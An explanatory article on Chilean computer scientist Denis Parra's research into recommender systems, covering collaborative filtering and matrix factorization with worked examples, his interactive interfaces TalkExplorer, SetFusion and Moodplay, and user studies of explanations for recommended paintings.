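# Denis Parra on explainable recommender systems and human-centered AI in Chile

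## Who Denis Parra is and how recommender systems work

Denis Parra is a computer scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (PUC) in Santiago. He studies recommender systems, software that predicts which items a person will want and shows a selection or ranking of them. Much of his work examines how much of the reasoning behind these recommendations users can see and how much they can change. In later work, he studies similar questions in medical AI.

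Parra earned the professional title of civil engineer in informatics in 2004 at the Universidad Austral in Valdivia, in southern Chile. His online CV lists a few years of software work after that, including consulting for an aquaculture firm and co-founding a small company. In 2008 he went to the University of Pittsburgh on a Fulbright scholarship for a doctorate under Peter Brusilovsky, during which he did research internships in Dublin and Barcelona. In *Aprendizaje profundo en sistemas de recomendación*, a Spanish-language article on deep learning in recommenders, Parra recalls taking a machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon in 2010. The course covered neural networks in one tentative class near the end, as an interesting method that few people used, but two years later they were in high demand.

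He finished his doctorate in 2013. According to his profile at ANID, Chile's state research agency, he has been at PUC since that year. He leads its Human-centered AI and Visualization group (HAIVis), which lists five lines of research: recommenders and their interfaces, information visualization, explainable AI, creative AI and medical applications.

Parra is also an associate researcher at the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), which four universities sponsor. CENIA's fact sheet of December 2024 lists human-centred AI as one of five research areas, but the area's principal researchers are Marcelo Mendoza and Claudia López, according to CENIA's *Líneas de investigación* page. Parra says he is a principal researcher at the Millennium Institute for Intelligent Healthcare Engineering (iHEALTH), which works on making medical imaging cheaper, faster and more widely available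 in Chile.

Parra's research focus has shifted over three grants from Fondecyt, a state fund for research projects. The first (2016–2018) was for "intelligent recommender system interfaces" to deal with information overload. The second (2019–2021) was for visual, interactive interfaces to explainable AI, with health care as the test area. The proposal, HAIVis' *Harnessing Information Visualization and Interactivity to Develop Interfaces for Explainable AI*, gives the group's experience with recommender interfaces as one of two reasons for thinking the work feasible. The third grant is for radiology report generation, the automatic writing of findings for a medical image. Parra's CV dates it 2023–2025, but the funder's record, ANID's *Multimodal, multitask and transfer learning for deep radiological report generation* (2023), gives 2026 as the end date. The grant's title doesn't mention interfaces,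 and most of the plan in HAIVis' *Multimodal, multitask and transfer learning for Deep radiological report generation* concerns models and data, although it still includes user studies with radiologists.

### How a recommender fills in the table

Parra set out the basic methods for Chilean readers in a Spanish article written after the field's 2016 conference. He starts the history at Xerox PARC in the early 1990s, where staff had more email than they could sort and built Tapestry, a system that filtered messages using the notes colleagues had left on them. Then came the Netflix Prize (2006–2009), which offered a million dollars for improving the company's film-rating predictor by 10%. The contest popularised one way of posing the problem. Draw a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, enter the ratings people have given, and predict the blanks. Parra's example uses four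 Chilean films:

| | Promedio rojo | Caluga o menta | Machuca | Sexo con amor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | ? |
| User 2 | 1 | ? | 5 | 3 |
| User 3 | 1 | 3 | ? | 1 |

What would User 3 give *Machuca*?

Collaborative filtering answers from the table alone, without knowing anything about the films. In its oldest form it first looks for users with similar tastes. There are several ways to measure similarity; a simple one is 1 divided by (1 + the average gap between two people's ratings of the films both have seen). Users 3 and 1 differ by 4 points on *Promedio rojo* and 1 point on *Caluga o menta*, an average of 2.5, so their similarity is 1/3.5, or 0.29. Users 3 and 2 agree on *Promedio rojo* and differ by 2 on *Sexo con amor*, which gives 1/2, or 0.5. The second step averages the neighbours' ratings of *Machuca*, weighted by similarity:

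(0.29 × 1 + 0.5 × 5) / (0.29 + 0.5) ≈ 3.5

Comparing rows gets slow with many users, so working systems more often compare columns (films that the same people rate alike). Both methods need ratings, and a new user or a new film has few. Parra says predictions tend to fail when under 2% of the cells are filled.

Content-based methods can recommend a film nobody has rated because they look at the films themselves. The system describes each film by a list of weighted features, builds a profile of the user from the films that user liked, and recommends the films closest to that profile. These methods predict ratings less accurately, and their recommendations are narrow. In Parra's example, a reader who keeps liking news about one football club ends up seeing only news about that club. He considers this fairly harmless in football but less so in politics.

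### Matrix factorization, and what its numbers leave out

The method that the Netflix Prize made popular is matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that gives each user and each item a short list of learned numbers, a vector. To predict a rating, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results:

predicted preference = user vector · item vector

Nobody chooses the numbers by hand. Training looks for the vectors $p_u$ (for users) and $q_i$ (for items) that minimise

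$$\sum (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\,(\|p_u\|^2 + \|q_i\|^2)$$

where the sum runs over the ratings $r_{ui}$ already in the table. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large numbers, so that the model doesn't simply memorise the ratings it has seen, and λ sets how heavy that penalty is.

Suppose each vector has two entries and training arrives at something like version A below. (These values are hand-picked for easy arithmetic; real systems use many more entries.)

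| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, −1.6) |
| User 2 | (0, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| User 3 | (0.2, 1) | (0.92, 0.44) |
| Promedio rojo | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.9, −1.7) |
| Caluga o menta | (1, 2.5) | (2.6, 0.7) |
| Machuca | (0.5, 2.5) | (2.3, 1.1) |
| Sexo con amor | (0.5, 1.3) | (1.34, 0.38) |

Version A reproduces all nine known ratings to within 0.4. For User 3 and *Machuca*, it predicts 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2.5 = 2.6.

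Nearly all of the 2.6 comes from the second entry, but this does not show that the second entry stands for serious drama and that User 3 likes serious drama. Version B rotates every vector in version A by the same angle. User 3 and *Machuca* now give 0.92 × 2.3 + 0.44 × 1.1, which is again 2.6, and the other eleven predictions are unchanged too. The vectors also keep their lengths, so the penalty is the same and training does not favour either version. Yet in version B most of the 2.6 comes from the first entry. An entry may happen to match something a person would recognise, but the method does not ensure this, so showing User 3 the numbers would not explain the prediction.

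The neighbour method gave a different prediction, 3.5, and the reason is easy to understand. User 2, whose ratings resemble yours, gave this film a 5. In a 2022 abstract that CENIA reproduces, Parra and his co-authors likewise call learned vectors "opaque and hard to explain to the users" and say that explanations for neighbour methods come naturally from similarity.

Later methods widened the gap. Recommender researchers began using deep neural networks in earnest around 2015 and 2016. Parra cites a comparison in which well-tuned matrix factorization did as well or better, but notes that the comparison left out images, text and context, where he would expect neural networks to help. He is more worried about explanation, because it is unclear how to honestly tell a user why a language model with 175 billion parameters (GPT-3, at the time) recommended a document.

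Hybrid recommenders combine the results of several methods so that one method can compensate for another's weaknesses. An even blend of the two predictions for *Machuca* gives about 3.1. Developers usually set the weights in advance by automatic optimisation. In his doctoral thesis, *User Controllability in a Hybrid Recommender System* (Parra Santander, 2013), Parra studied what happens when users set the weights themselves, with a slider for each method. If User 3 gave the neighbours' prediction three times as much weight as the one from the learned vectors, the result would rise to 3.3. This hardly matters with three films, but with hundreds of candidates, changing the weights can reorder the whole list. Parra and his collaborators built several interfaces, including TalkExplorer, SetFusion and Moodplay, that let people see and steer recommendations in various ways.

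### Transparency, explanation, control and trust

Writing about these systems often runs four ideas together, and a good deal in Parra's research depends on keeping them apart.

A system is transparent to the extent that users can see how it reached its output. An explanation tells the user why the system produced a particular output, but it need not make the system transparent. In their survey *Interactive recommender systems*, He, Parra and Verbert (2016) use the word "justification" for explanations that give a reason without showing the workings. Their example is Amazon's message that it recommends products "based on the products you recently purchased". The message may be true and useful, but it doesn't show how Amazon got from the purchases to the recommendations. They say justification is sometimes the better choice, for instance when the method is too complicated to describe.

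User control is a user's ability to change what the system takes into account, through ratings, filters or sliders. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the output.

One of these can exist without the others. User 3 may trust the system because its last five suggestions were good, without knowing how it works. If the screen shows that the *Machuca* prediction relies on User 2 but offers no way to drop User 2 as a neighbour, User 3 can understand the recommendation but not change it. Sliders with meaningless labels would give control without understanding. Explanations can also have different aims. Parra Santander uses Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff's list of seven, which treats transparency, trustworthiness and persuasiveness as separate aims. For example, a message can persuade someone to watch a film without saying anything true about why it was recommended.

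Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the outputs of AI models understandable to people, and visual XAI does this with charts, maps or other interactive graphics. The 2019 proposal from HAIVis gives the example of a doctor choosing a treatment with an AI model that shows which parts of the patient's record it used, how uncertain it is and when it could fail. According to the proposal, such explanations can help people understand the system, eventually trust it and feel in control. One of these outcomes doesn't necessarily lead to the next, and a good explanation should lower trust when it reveals a bad reason for the model's output. The proposal also criticizes XAI research at the time for mostly developing algorithms and seldom testing the explanations on real users.

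### Why accuracy is not enough

The standard way to test a recommender is to hide some known ratings, have it predict them, and measure the errors. The usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If User 3 had actually rated *Machuca* 4, the neighbour method would have been off by 0.5 and matrix factorization by 1.4, so the neighbour method would have scored better.

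We learn something about the two methods from that result, but little about User 3. The test can only use items people have already found and rated, while a recommender is most useful for items they haven't. The test also doesn't account for the occasion. Parra points out that a person needs a different film suggestion when watching with a seven-year-old brother than when watching with a partner. And because the test scores each prediction separately, ten near-identical films can score as well as a varied list.

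In the same article he says that judging a recommender by RMSE alone does harm, and that small improvements in RMSE are not correlated at all with greater satisfaction. The thesis makes a milder claim, that accuracy "does not always correlate with a good user experience". This is easier to defend, because a recommender with terrible predictions will satisfy nobody.

To find out whether a recommender serves people well, researchers need a user study, an experiment in which people use a system and researchers measure their behaviour and opinions. Parra Santander reviews earlier studies whose findings could not have come from past ratings alone. In a study of 210 users of the film site MovieLens, 86% of survey respondents wanted explanations added to the interface, though the researchers couldn't show that explanations helped people pick better films. In a study of a recommender for energy-saving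 measures, people who knew the subject were happier with more control, while novices were happier with less. A music study with 84 participants found that extra control reliably raised satisfaction only among people with a strong interest in music. More control also takes more effort, because users have to work the interface before choosing instead of picking from a ready-made list.

User studies can mislead too. In a questionnaire, someone who enjoyed one feature of a system may rate everything else about it more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. The thesis therefore combines questionnaires with accuracy measures and logs of what people did on the screen, such as which controls they touched and which items they saved.

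## Interfaces that let users see and steer recommendations

Between 2012 and 2016, Parra and his collaborators built and tested three interfaces that let people work with a visualization of the recommendations as well as a ranked list. TalkExplorer and SetFusion help people at academic conferences choose talks, and Moodplay recommends music artists. The researchers studied whether the visualization helps people understand more and choose better, and whether it is worth the effort to learn.

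Other groups were building similar systems. He and colleagues examined 24 of them in 2016 and sorted them with a simple scheme. A recommender holds data about the user, sometimes data about the occasion, some intermediate results (such as a list of like-minded users) and the recommendations themselves. The algorithm stays hidden, but an interface can show any of the other four and let the user change them. PeerChooser (2008) puts the user at the centre of a web of similar users, and dragging a genre closer to the centre gives it more weight. TasteWeights (2012) draws lines from a person's tastes to the recommendations and puts a slider on each taste.

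Fourteen of the 24 systems offered some control. Eleven of those let users change how recommendations were calculated, while the other three, including TalkExplorer, only let them explore the results. Eleven systems aimed at transparency and seven at justification. Only one, the Diversity Donut, addressed variety, by letting users widen or narrow the range of opinions they saw. Only two dealt with the user's situation, and both focused on mood.

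The survey reports that control and satisfaction generally go together, but some results complicate this. Parra's 2018 lecture slides, *Evaluación de Recomendadores Centrada en el Usuario*, summarise a TasteWeights study by Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues with 267 participants. People who saw the full diagram recognised more of the recommended music, which raised their trust in the system but lowered their satisfaction with it. This is presumably because a recommender that suggests bands people already know is reliable but not very useful.

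### TalkExplorer

TalkExplorer runs on top of Conference Navigator, a website where conference attendees can browse the programme, bookmark and tag talks, and follow one another. The site already had two recommenders. One compares the words in talks you have bookmarked with those in other talks, and the other compares the tags you use with the tags other people have put on talks. Each recommender had its own page, and other people's bookmarks were on separate pages.

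Verbert, Parra and colleagues, in *Visualizing Recommendations to Support Exploration, Transparency and Controllability* (2013), argued that none of these sources is reliable enough alone. You have a better reason to attend a talk if a recommender picks it and two colleagues you trust have also bookmarked it. Their interface therefore treats recommenders as "agents", whose picks work much like a person's bookmarks, and lets users combine agents, people and tags freely.

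The user picks from a panel on the left that lists the two agents, the tags and fifteen other attendees (people the user follows or is connected to, and people with similar bookmarks). Each choice appears on a central canvas as a labelled circle, with its talks as yellow dots around it. Talks that two sources share form a separate cluster between them. Clicking a cluster lists its talks on the right. Choosing which sources to compare does not change how the recommenders calculate their results.

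The team tested it in 2012 with fourteen people at a hypertext conference and seven at a user modelling conference. Each participant had to find a new talk three times, once through other people's bookmarks, once through the agents and once through tags. The researchers recorded the screens, asked participants to think aloud, and counted how often they bookmarked a talk after looking at each kind of set.

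| What participants looked at | How often it led to a bookmark |
|---|---|
| One person's bookmarks | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| Talks two people shared | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| Talks three people shared | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Talks four people shared | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Word-based agent alone | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Tag-based agent alone | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Both agents | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Both agents and another source | 4 of 8 (50%) |
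| One tag | 6% |
| A tag and one other source | 8 of 19 (42%) |

Across all tasks, the success rate rose from 22% with one source to 57% with four, and the difference between one source and several was statistically significant. But when the researchers tested people, agents and tags separately, only tags showed a significant gain from adding another source, and the gains for people and agents could easily be due to chance. Much of the overall improvement may therefore reflect how little a single tag helped.

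Verbert and colleagues also report "yield", the number of talks chosen divided by the number of talks in the sets where someone made a choice. It rose from 8% for one person's bookmarks to 66% for talks that two people shared. Most of this increase reflects the smaller size of the shared sets. Participants chose one talk from each successful set, and these sets averaged twelve talks for one person (276 talks in 23 sets) but one and a half for two people (six talks in four sets). Small sets are still useful because they leave less to read, and the success rate for two people was about the same as for one.

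Participants liked the display, giving it a median of 4 out of 5 for showing why the system had recommended a talk, though several couldn't tell why those particular fifteen people were on the list. They were also close to an ideal audience, on average rating their own knowledge of visualisation above 4 out of 5 and their knowledge of recommenders at 3.7. The authors warn that the participants may not be typical even of conference attendees.

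The three set tasks raise another doubt, because they specified which sources participants should explore. In a later field study, attendees could use TalkExplorer as they wished. According to Parra's slides, combinations of sources were as effective as before, but 84% of explorations went to clusters from a single source, so attendees mostly did not use the feature the interface was built around.

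### SetFusion

Parra, Brusilovsky and Christoph Trattner presented SetFusion, also built on Conference Navigator, in 2014. *User-controllable Personalization*, a 2015 article by Parra and Brusilovsky, describes it most fully. TalkExplorer's users had struggled with more than three sources at once, so SetFusion has only three, all recommendation methods. The first ranks talks by how many people have bookmarked them, the second by how closely their text matches papers the user has chosen before, and the third by how often other researchers have cited their authors.

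Each method has a colour and a slider. A Venn diagram below the sliders has three overlapping ellipses, with a dot for every recommended talk. Clicking on an ellipse or an overlap limits the list to the talks in it. The list shows thirty talks at first, with coloured bars beside each title to show which methods recommended it. When the user moves a slider and presses the update button, the system recalculates the ranking.

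The three methods score talks on different scales, so SetFusion throws the scores away and keeps only each talk's position in each method's list:

$$\text{score}(i) = \left(\sum_{m \in M} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{i,m}} \times W_m\right) \times |M_i|$$

$M$ is the set of three methods, $\text{rank}_{i,m}$ is the position of talk $i$ in the list from method $m$, $W_m$ is the setting of the slider for method $m$, and $|M_i|$ is the number of methods that recommended the talk. A method that didn't recommend the talk adds nothing to the sum.

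In an invented example, talk P has the most bookmarks, but the other two methods don't recommend it. Talk Q ranks second on content and fifth on citations. Talk R ranks eighth on every list.

| Talk | Bookmarks | Content | Citations | All sliders at 0.5 | Bookmark slider moved to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | – | – | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | – | 2nd | 5th | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| R | 8th | 8th | 8th | 0.56 | 0.75 |

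With all three sliders at 0.5, R scores (0.5/8 + 0.5/8 + 0.5/8) × 3 = 0.56, and the order is Q, R, P. Moving the bookmark slider to 1 reverses it to P, R, Q.

R scores surprisingly well for a talk that no method ranks highly, because the last factor in the formula triples its score for being recommended by all three methods. Read literally, the formula keeps that factor even when a slider is at zero. Suppose a user turns off everything except bookmarks. A talk that is fourth on all three lists then scores 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 and beats a talk that is second on the bookmark list and absent from the others, which scores 0.5. The result differs slightly from the bookmark order the user asked for. Favoring talks that several methods recommend is reasonable if agreement between methods is a good sign, but the sliders alone don't show that the formula does this.

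Talks that several methods agree on do seem to be better recommendations. In the 2015 study, SetFusion users gave an average rating of 3.28 out of 5 to talks that all three methods recommended, and 2.17 to talks that only the citation method recommended. The pattern was the same with a plain list (2.96 against 2.29), which didn't show which method had recommended each talk. This supports the idea behind TalkExplorer better than TalkExplorer's own studies do. Parra and Brusilovsky think the diagram also raised the ratings of talks that all three methods recommended, from 2.96 to 3.28. But each of those averages has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the difference could be due to chance.

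The study had 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon, mostly doctoral students or people with doctorates. Each used both SetFusion and a plain list without sliders, diagram or coloured bars. The list drew on the same three methods, but with fixed weights. Half the participants started with SetFusion and half with the list. They first marked the papers they found relevant at one past conference, which the system used to make recommendations. Then, for each interface, they picked at least fifteen papers from a different year's conference as if preparing to attend. Afterwards they rated all the papers they had seen.

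People bookmarked about as many papers with SetFusion (15.6 each) as with the list (16.0), and average ratings were nearly the same (2.46 and 2.48). SetFusion did better on mean average precision, which is higher when relevant papers are near the top of the ranking. But the authors point out that this compares one fixed list with a series of lists that users had re-sorted, so it isn't quite like for like.

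The clearest gain was in how strongly participants agreed that they knew why the system had recommended a talk, which rose by about 1.1 points on the questionnaire. They were also more satisfied, more confident of not having missed anything and more willing to use the system again, but only if they had used the plain list first. The authors suggest that starting with the list let people learn the task before they had to learn the controls.

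Thirty-six people preferred SetFusion, four liked both, and nobody preferred the plain list. This result deserves somewhat less weight because everyone saw both versions and could tell which one was new.

Participants made 58% of their bookmarks after moving the sliders, 28% after filtering with the diagram and only 13% without using either. In the field, too, SetFusion's users spread their attention more than TalkExplorer's had. In Parra's comparison, 48% of the SetFusion users' explorations were of overlaps. He thinks a Venn diagram is a more natural way to show overlaps.

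What did all this cost in effort? When asked, 60% of participants said the plain list took more effort and 17.5% said SetFusion did. The clock gives a different answer:

| | Used first | Used second |
|---|---|---|
| SetFusion | 14.9 minutes | 14.9 minutes |
| Plain list | 12.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

Once people knew the task, they took about half as long with the plain list as with SetFusion, and the papers they chose were about as good. Parra and Brusilovsky admit that the extra time could mean either engagement or confusion, but they favour engagement because the questionnaire answers were positive. They may be right, but someone choosing talks the night before a conference is in more of a hurry than a participant paid $12 an hour.

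The task may also have been too easy to need the controls. No list was longer than sixty papers, and three participants said that reading the whole list was simpler than learning the new tools. Native English speakers, who can skim titles faster, used the sliders and the diagram about half as much as everyone else. One participant complained of having "too many things in my head" and stopped using everything but the sliders. The two tools also seemed to compete, since the more people used the sliders, the less useful they found the diagram. These results suggest that controls are useful when there is a lot to sort through and the user can't do it at a glance. The authors expected SetFusion to be more valuable for harder tasks, which this study didn't include.

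Venn diagrams also become hard to read with more than about three ellipses. Some of the same researchers returned to the problem with IntersectionExplorer, which PUC HAIVis' *Publications* page dates to 2018. The same page lists a 2022 workshop paper in which Parra connects his work on user control with visual XAI.

### Moodplay

The Moodplay studies varied the amount of user control step by step, which neither conference tool did. Moodplay was Ivana Andjelkovic's dissertation project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Parra and John O'Donovan co-authored the papers with her.

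*Moodplay* (Andjelkovic, Parra and O'Donovan, 2016) started with 4,927 artists. A commercial music database had tagged each with five to twenty of 289 possible moods, such as "bittersweet" or "rowdy". Correspondence analysis, a statistical method, reduced those 289 dimensions to two, placing artists with similar moods close together on a map.

The axes of such a map, like the learned vectors in matrix factorization, are not guaranteed to mean anything. Moodplay therefore colours the moods instead of labelling the axes. The colours follow a classification of musical emotions from psychology and show whether a mood belongs to "sublimity", "vitality" or "unease", or to a further group for moods that fit none of these. The three main groups turned out to form clusters on the map, so users can navigate by colour without knowing what the axes mean.

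The user first names some favourite artists. If there are three, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), the system places a marker for the user at their average position, (1, 1), and draws a circle around it. It picks the ten artists inside the circle whose songs sound most like the user's favourites, judging by timbre, tempo, loudness and key, and recommends the five of those ten nearest the marker.

Users can change this in two ways. A slider sets how much mood matters by resizing the circle. A small circle admits only artists with a very similar mood, while a large one gives sound more weight. Users can also drag the marker, for instance from gloomy to playful. The most elaborate version stores the marker's earlier positions and keeps recommending artists from them. Each step back adds a fixed penalty to an artist's distance, so recent positions count for more.

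The team recruited 397 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, paid them $1.30 each and kept the 240 who passed attention checks. Each person used one of four versions:

| Version | What users had | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of recommendations | 68 |
| 2 | The list and a map to look at | 60 |
| 3 | The list, a map they could move around in, and the mood slider | 51 |
| 4 | Everything in version 3, and the trail | 61 |

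Sessions lasted about six minutes with the first two versions and eight with the others. Some of the extra time must have been spent rating artists, because participants had to rate at least two in every new list they produced. They found the plain list significantly less confusing than any of the three versions with a map. Map users agreed more than list users that the system helped them understand and compare artists' moods, but the difference just missed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.019 against 0.0167). The researchers suspect that the marker and the trail were too demanding for participants.

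An indexing error gave 37% of the artists substantially incorrect mood data, which put them in the wrong places on the map. Andjelkovic and colleagues disclose this and therefore give less weight to the ratings than to how people behaved and what they said about the experience. But the error also affects what people said, since someone who reported understanding the artists' moods better may have learned something false. The questionnaire measured whether participants felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they could correctly identify the mood of an artist's music.

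A second study, with 279 participants, again compared four versions. In *Moodplay*, Andjelkovic, Parra and O'Donovan (2019) report that the map made people more accepting of the recommendations and helped them understand both the recommendations and the mood data. Andjelkovic's (2016) dissertation, *Interactive Latent Space for Mood-Based Music Recommendation*, which draws on both studies, adds that the map made recommendations seem more accurate without improving the algorithm's predictions. The map may have helped people see what was good about the recommendations, or its attractive design may have made any recommendation seem better.

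Opinions of the system generally improved as Andjelkovic added the map and then interaction, but too much of either could overload people. The version with the most interaction produced the biggest changes in how people rated the recommendations, up for some and down for others. An average would hide this split, which fits earlier findings that control suits some people much better than others. The sessions were too short to show who would keep moving the marker after a month.

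Moving around the map led people to a wider variety of artists, but adding the trail narrowed it again. This is probably because the trail keeps bringing back artists from the places users have just left, even when they drag the marker to a new part of the map to find something different.

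## Explaining outputs and testing the explanations with people

The SetFusion and Moodplay studies changed what people saw on the screen but kept much the same recommendation method, so they couldn't show whether a good explanation makes up for poor recommendations. Parra and three colleagues at PUC tested this with paintings in *The Effect of Explanations and Algorithmic Accuracy on Visual Recommender Systems* (Dominguez, Messina et al., 2019). They compared an accurate recommender that is hard to explain with a less accurate one that is easy to explain.

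### Explaining recommended paintings

The paintings came from UGallery, an online shop for original art. Each work is one of a kind and leaves the site once sold, so collaborative filtering has almost no data to learn from. Both recommenders therefore used the images.

The first method passed each image through AlexNet, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and kept the 4,096 numbers it produced. Nobody can say what any one of these numbers stands for. The second method measured seven properties that earlier researchers had linked to attractive photos on Flickr: brightness, saturation, sharpness, colourfulness, contrast, entropy (how varied the grey tones are) and naturalness (based on pixels that resemble sky, grass or skin).

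From there the two worked identically. Each scored a new painting $i$ for user $u$ by comparing its numbers $V_i$ with those of the paintings $P_u$ the user had liked, and averaging the $k$ highest similarities:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} \max_{j \in P_u}{}^{(r)}\ \text{sim}(V_i, V_j)$$

Here $\max^{(r)}$ is the $r$-th highest value. Suppose you liked ten paintings, and a new one has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to three of them and 0.1 to the rest. With $k = 3$ it scores 0.8, while averaging all ten similarities would give 0.31. The researchers kept only the closest matches because buyers tend to want something that resembles part of what they like.

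Two hundred people on Mechanical Turk completed the study for 40 cents each, and 121 passed the attention checks. Participants marked at least ten paintings as liked, then rated ten recommendations from each recommender.

One group saw no explanations. A second saw, beside each recommendation, the three most similar paintings they had liked. For the recommender that used the seven properties, a third group saw a bar chart of those properties and one similar painting. A chart of the neural recommender's 4,096 numbers would not have helped because the numbers have no meaning to people, so for that recommender the third group saw the three most similar paintings, as the second group did. In each cell below, the neural recommender comes first and the seven-property one second. Ratings are out of 5, and all other scores are out of 100.

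| Explanation | Understood why | Matched my interests | Trusted it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 51.4 | 69.0 / 53.6 | 69.3 / 63.7 | 3.55 / 3.23 |
| Similar paintings | 83.5 / 74.0 | 80.0 / 61.7 | 75.9 / 62.7 | 3.67 / 3.00 |
| Similar paintings / bar chart | 84.2 / 70.4 | 82.3 / 56.2 | 77.7 / 55.4 | 3.90 / 2.99 |

Explanations clearly made people feel they understood the recommendations, whichever recommender they used. But the weaker recommender's ratings were slightly lower with explanations than without, and people who saw the bar chart trusted it least, although the chart was the only explanation that showed which properties the recommender used.

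It is hard to tell whether the chart was worse than the similar paintings. The second and third groups saw identical screens for the neural recommender, yet their satisfaction with the interface differed by almost seven points (76.6 and 69.9). The chart's deficit in trust, 7.3 points, is about the same size. The researchers acknowledge that the chart also came with one similar painting instead of three. The paper also gives the threshold for comparing screens as 0.05/3 = 0.0017, but 0.05/3 is 0.0167. If the team used the smaller number, the test was ten times too strict and may have missed real differences.

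Dominguez, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Algorithmic and HCI aspects for explaining recommendations of artistic images* that "more transparency is not always the best option". The evidence supports a more modest claim, that the more transparent screen brought no visible benefit. They also advise developers to get the recommendations right before working on explanations.

The same article reports a second study, in which 177 participants used a newer neural recommender that showed a single similar painting as the explanation. Half used phones and half used computers. Some always saw the explanation, while others had to press a button to see it. Having the choice made no significant difference, although Parra's earlier work on user control had led the team to expect that people would prefer it. Participants mostly agreed that the explanations made sense (71 to 84 out of 100,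 depending on the version), but gave middling scores for whether they had used them to decide (47 to 55).

### When "because you liked this" is not the reason

In the first art study, "similar to these paintings you liked" was a fair description of the calculation, because the score was an average of such similarities. The second study's recommender worked in two steps. A neural network first condensed everything the user had liked into one vector and used it to pick 100 candidates. The system then compared candidates with individual paintings to put together the final ten. The explanation described only the second step.

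The mismatch can be much larger. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a developer can attach similar-item explanations to any recommender, because the measure of similarity need not come from the recommender. This makes them easy to add, but it also means that "because you liked X" can appear under a recommendation that had little to do with X.

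*Similarity-Based Explanations meet Matrix Factorization via Structure-Preserving Embeddings* (Marinho, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), which Parra co-wrote, shows that distances between the vectors learned by matrix factorization don't match the distances in the original ratings. This is a problem for the obvious remedy of measuring similarity between the learned vectors.

The four Chilean films show how distances between films can change while predictions stay the same. In version A of the hand-picked vectors, the film nearest to *Machuca* (0.5, 2.5) is *Caluga o menta* (1, 2.5), at a distance of 0.5. *Sexo con amor* (0.5, 1.3) is 1.2 away. Multiplying every film's first number by four and dividing every user's first number by four cancel out in the predictions, but *Caluga o menta* is now 2 away from *Machuca*, while *Sexo con amor* is still 1.2 away. An explanation based on the nearest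 film would then cite *Sexo con amor*, which User 3 rated 1, instead of *Caluga o menta*, which User 3 rated 3. The penalty on large numbers would steer training away from this stretched version, but it doesn't make the distances match people's ratings.

Training usually starts from random vectors and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error, and different starting points can lead to very different vectors. Marinho and colleagues start from vectors that already preserve the structure of the rating table, then train as usual. In their experiments, this produced explanations very similar to those of neighbour methods without making predictions worse. Fine-tuning these vectors made plain matrix factorization as accurate as the best-known methods for predicting ratings.

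The explanation now agrees with the ratings, which is a real improvement, but it is still not quite the model's reason, because the prediction does not involve looking up similar films. *ProtoMF* describes a more direct approach, which changes the calculation so that each prediction breaks down into contributions from "prototypes", representatives of the data. An explanation can then list the contributions that made up the score.

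### Explanations for different people

Parra gave two keynotes in 2022 on what explainable AI could learn from recommender systems. In the abstract of the September talk, *From User Control and Explainability in Recommendation Interfaces to Visual XAI*, he notes that recommender researchers had studied transparency and explanation for more than two decades. Yet when DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched its explainable AI programme in 2017, researchers outside the field seldom cited that work. He cites a 2018 study by Ashraf Abdul and colleagues, who found that research communities working on similar problems rarely cite one another.

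The two-page abstract has no citation counts, so the specific complaint about recommenders rests largely on Parra's knowledge of the field. Some indirect evidence suggests that XAI researchers missed something useful. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of XAI papers from 2014 to 2020 in which only one in five tested explanations with users. Recommender researchers had been running such tests since at least 2000.

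Parra's March keynote at the APEx-UI 2022 workshop compared visual interfaces for recommenders with newer ones for XAI. In CENIA's *Denis Parra was keynote speaker at Workshop APEx-UI 2022* (2022), he said that explanation methods currently "generate answers independent of the recipient" and suggested that visualization could help tailor them. He said that nobody explains a physical phenomenon in the same detail to a school pupil and a university physics student, and that Alexa shouldn't make suggestions in the same way to a child and an adult.

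This was too sweeping as a description of recommender research. Wardatzky and colleagues mention an earlier survey that had already found 48 publications on users' needs and personalized explanations in recommender systems. But they also show how little researchers know about which explanations suit which users. They examined 124 papers from 2017 to 2022, containing 158 user studies, and found that the participants often didn't represent the people who use such systems. The studies' methods also differed too much for their results to be pooled.

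Parra's own art studies have some of the same limits. All the participants were adults recruited through Mechanical Turk. Wardatzky and colleagues cite research showing that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and better paid than their country's average. About two thirds of the first study's participants were between 25 and 40. The researchers found that people who spent more time making art were more satisfied with the system, but designers can't tell from this what to show them.

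Some of the studies in the survey's background section support tailoring. Personality affects which messages persuade people, though the effects for the same personality type differed between films and online shopping. Participants in a music study were poor judges of which kind of message would persuade them most, so letting people choose their own explanations may not work well.

However, these studies measured persuasion, while Parra's physics comparison is about understanding. A good teacher leaves out detail for younger pupils but keeps the lesson true. A system that tailors its message to persuade someone may use whichever reason works best, even if it is false. One of the studies used tailored messages to interest people in films they had not wanted to watch.

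Language models can easily reword an explanation for a child or an expert, but the system still has to supply a true explanation. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) work in what seems a sensible order. They start from a form of matrix factorization with explicit user types and scores on the same scale as the ratings, then use a language model to describe its workings in plain words.

### What to measure

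Studies of explanations often measure different things under the same name. Wardatzky and colleagues found that papers claiming to test "scrutability" (whether users can tell a system it is wrong) had instead asked people how much control they felt they had. Some automatic tests compare an explanation's text with online reviews, which can show whether it reads like a review but not whether it gives the system's reason for the recommendation.

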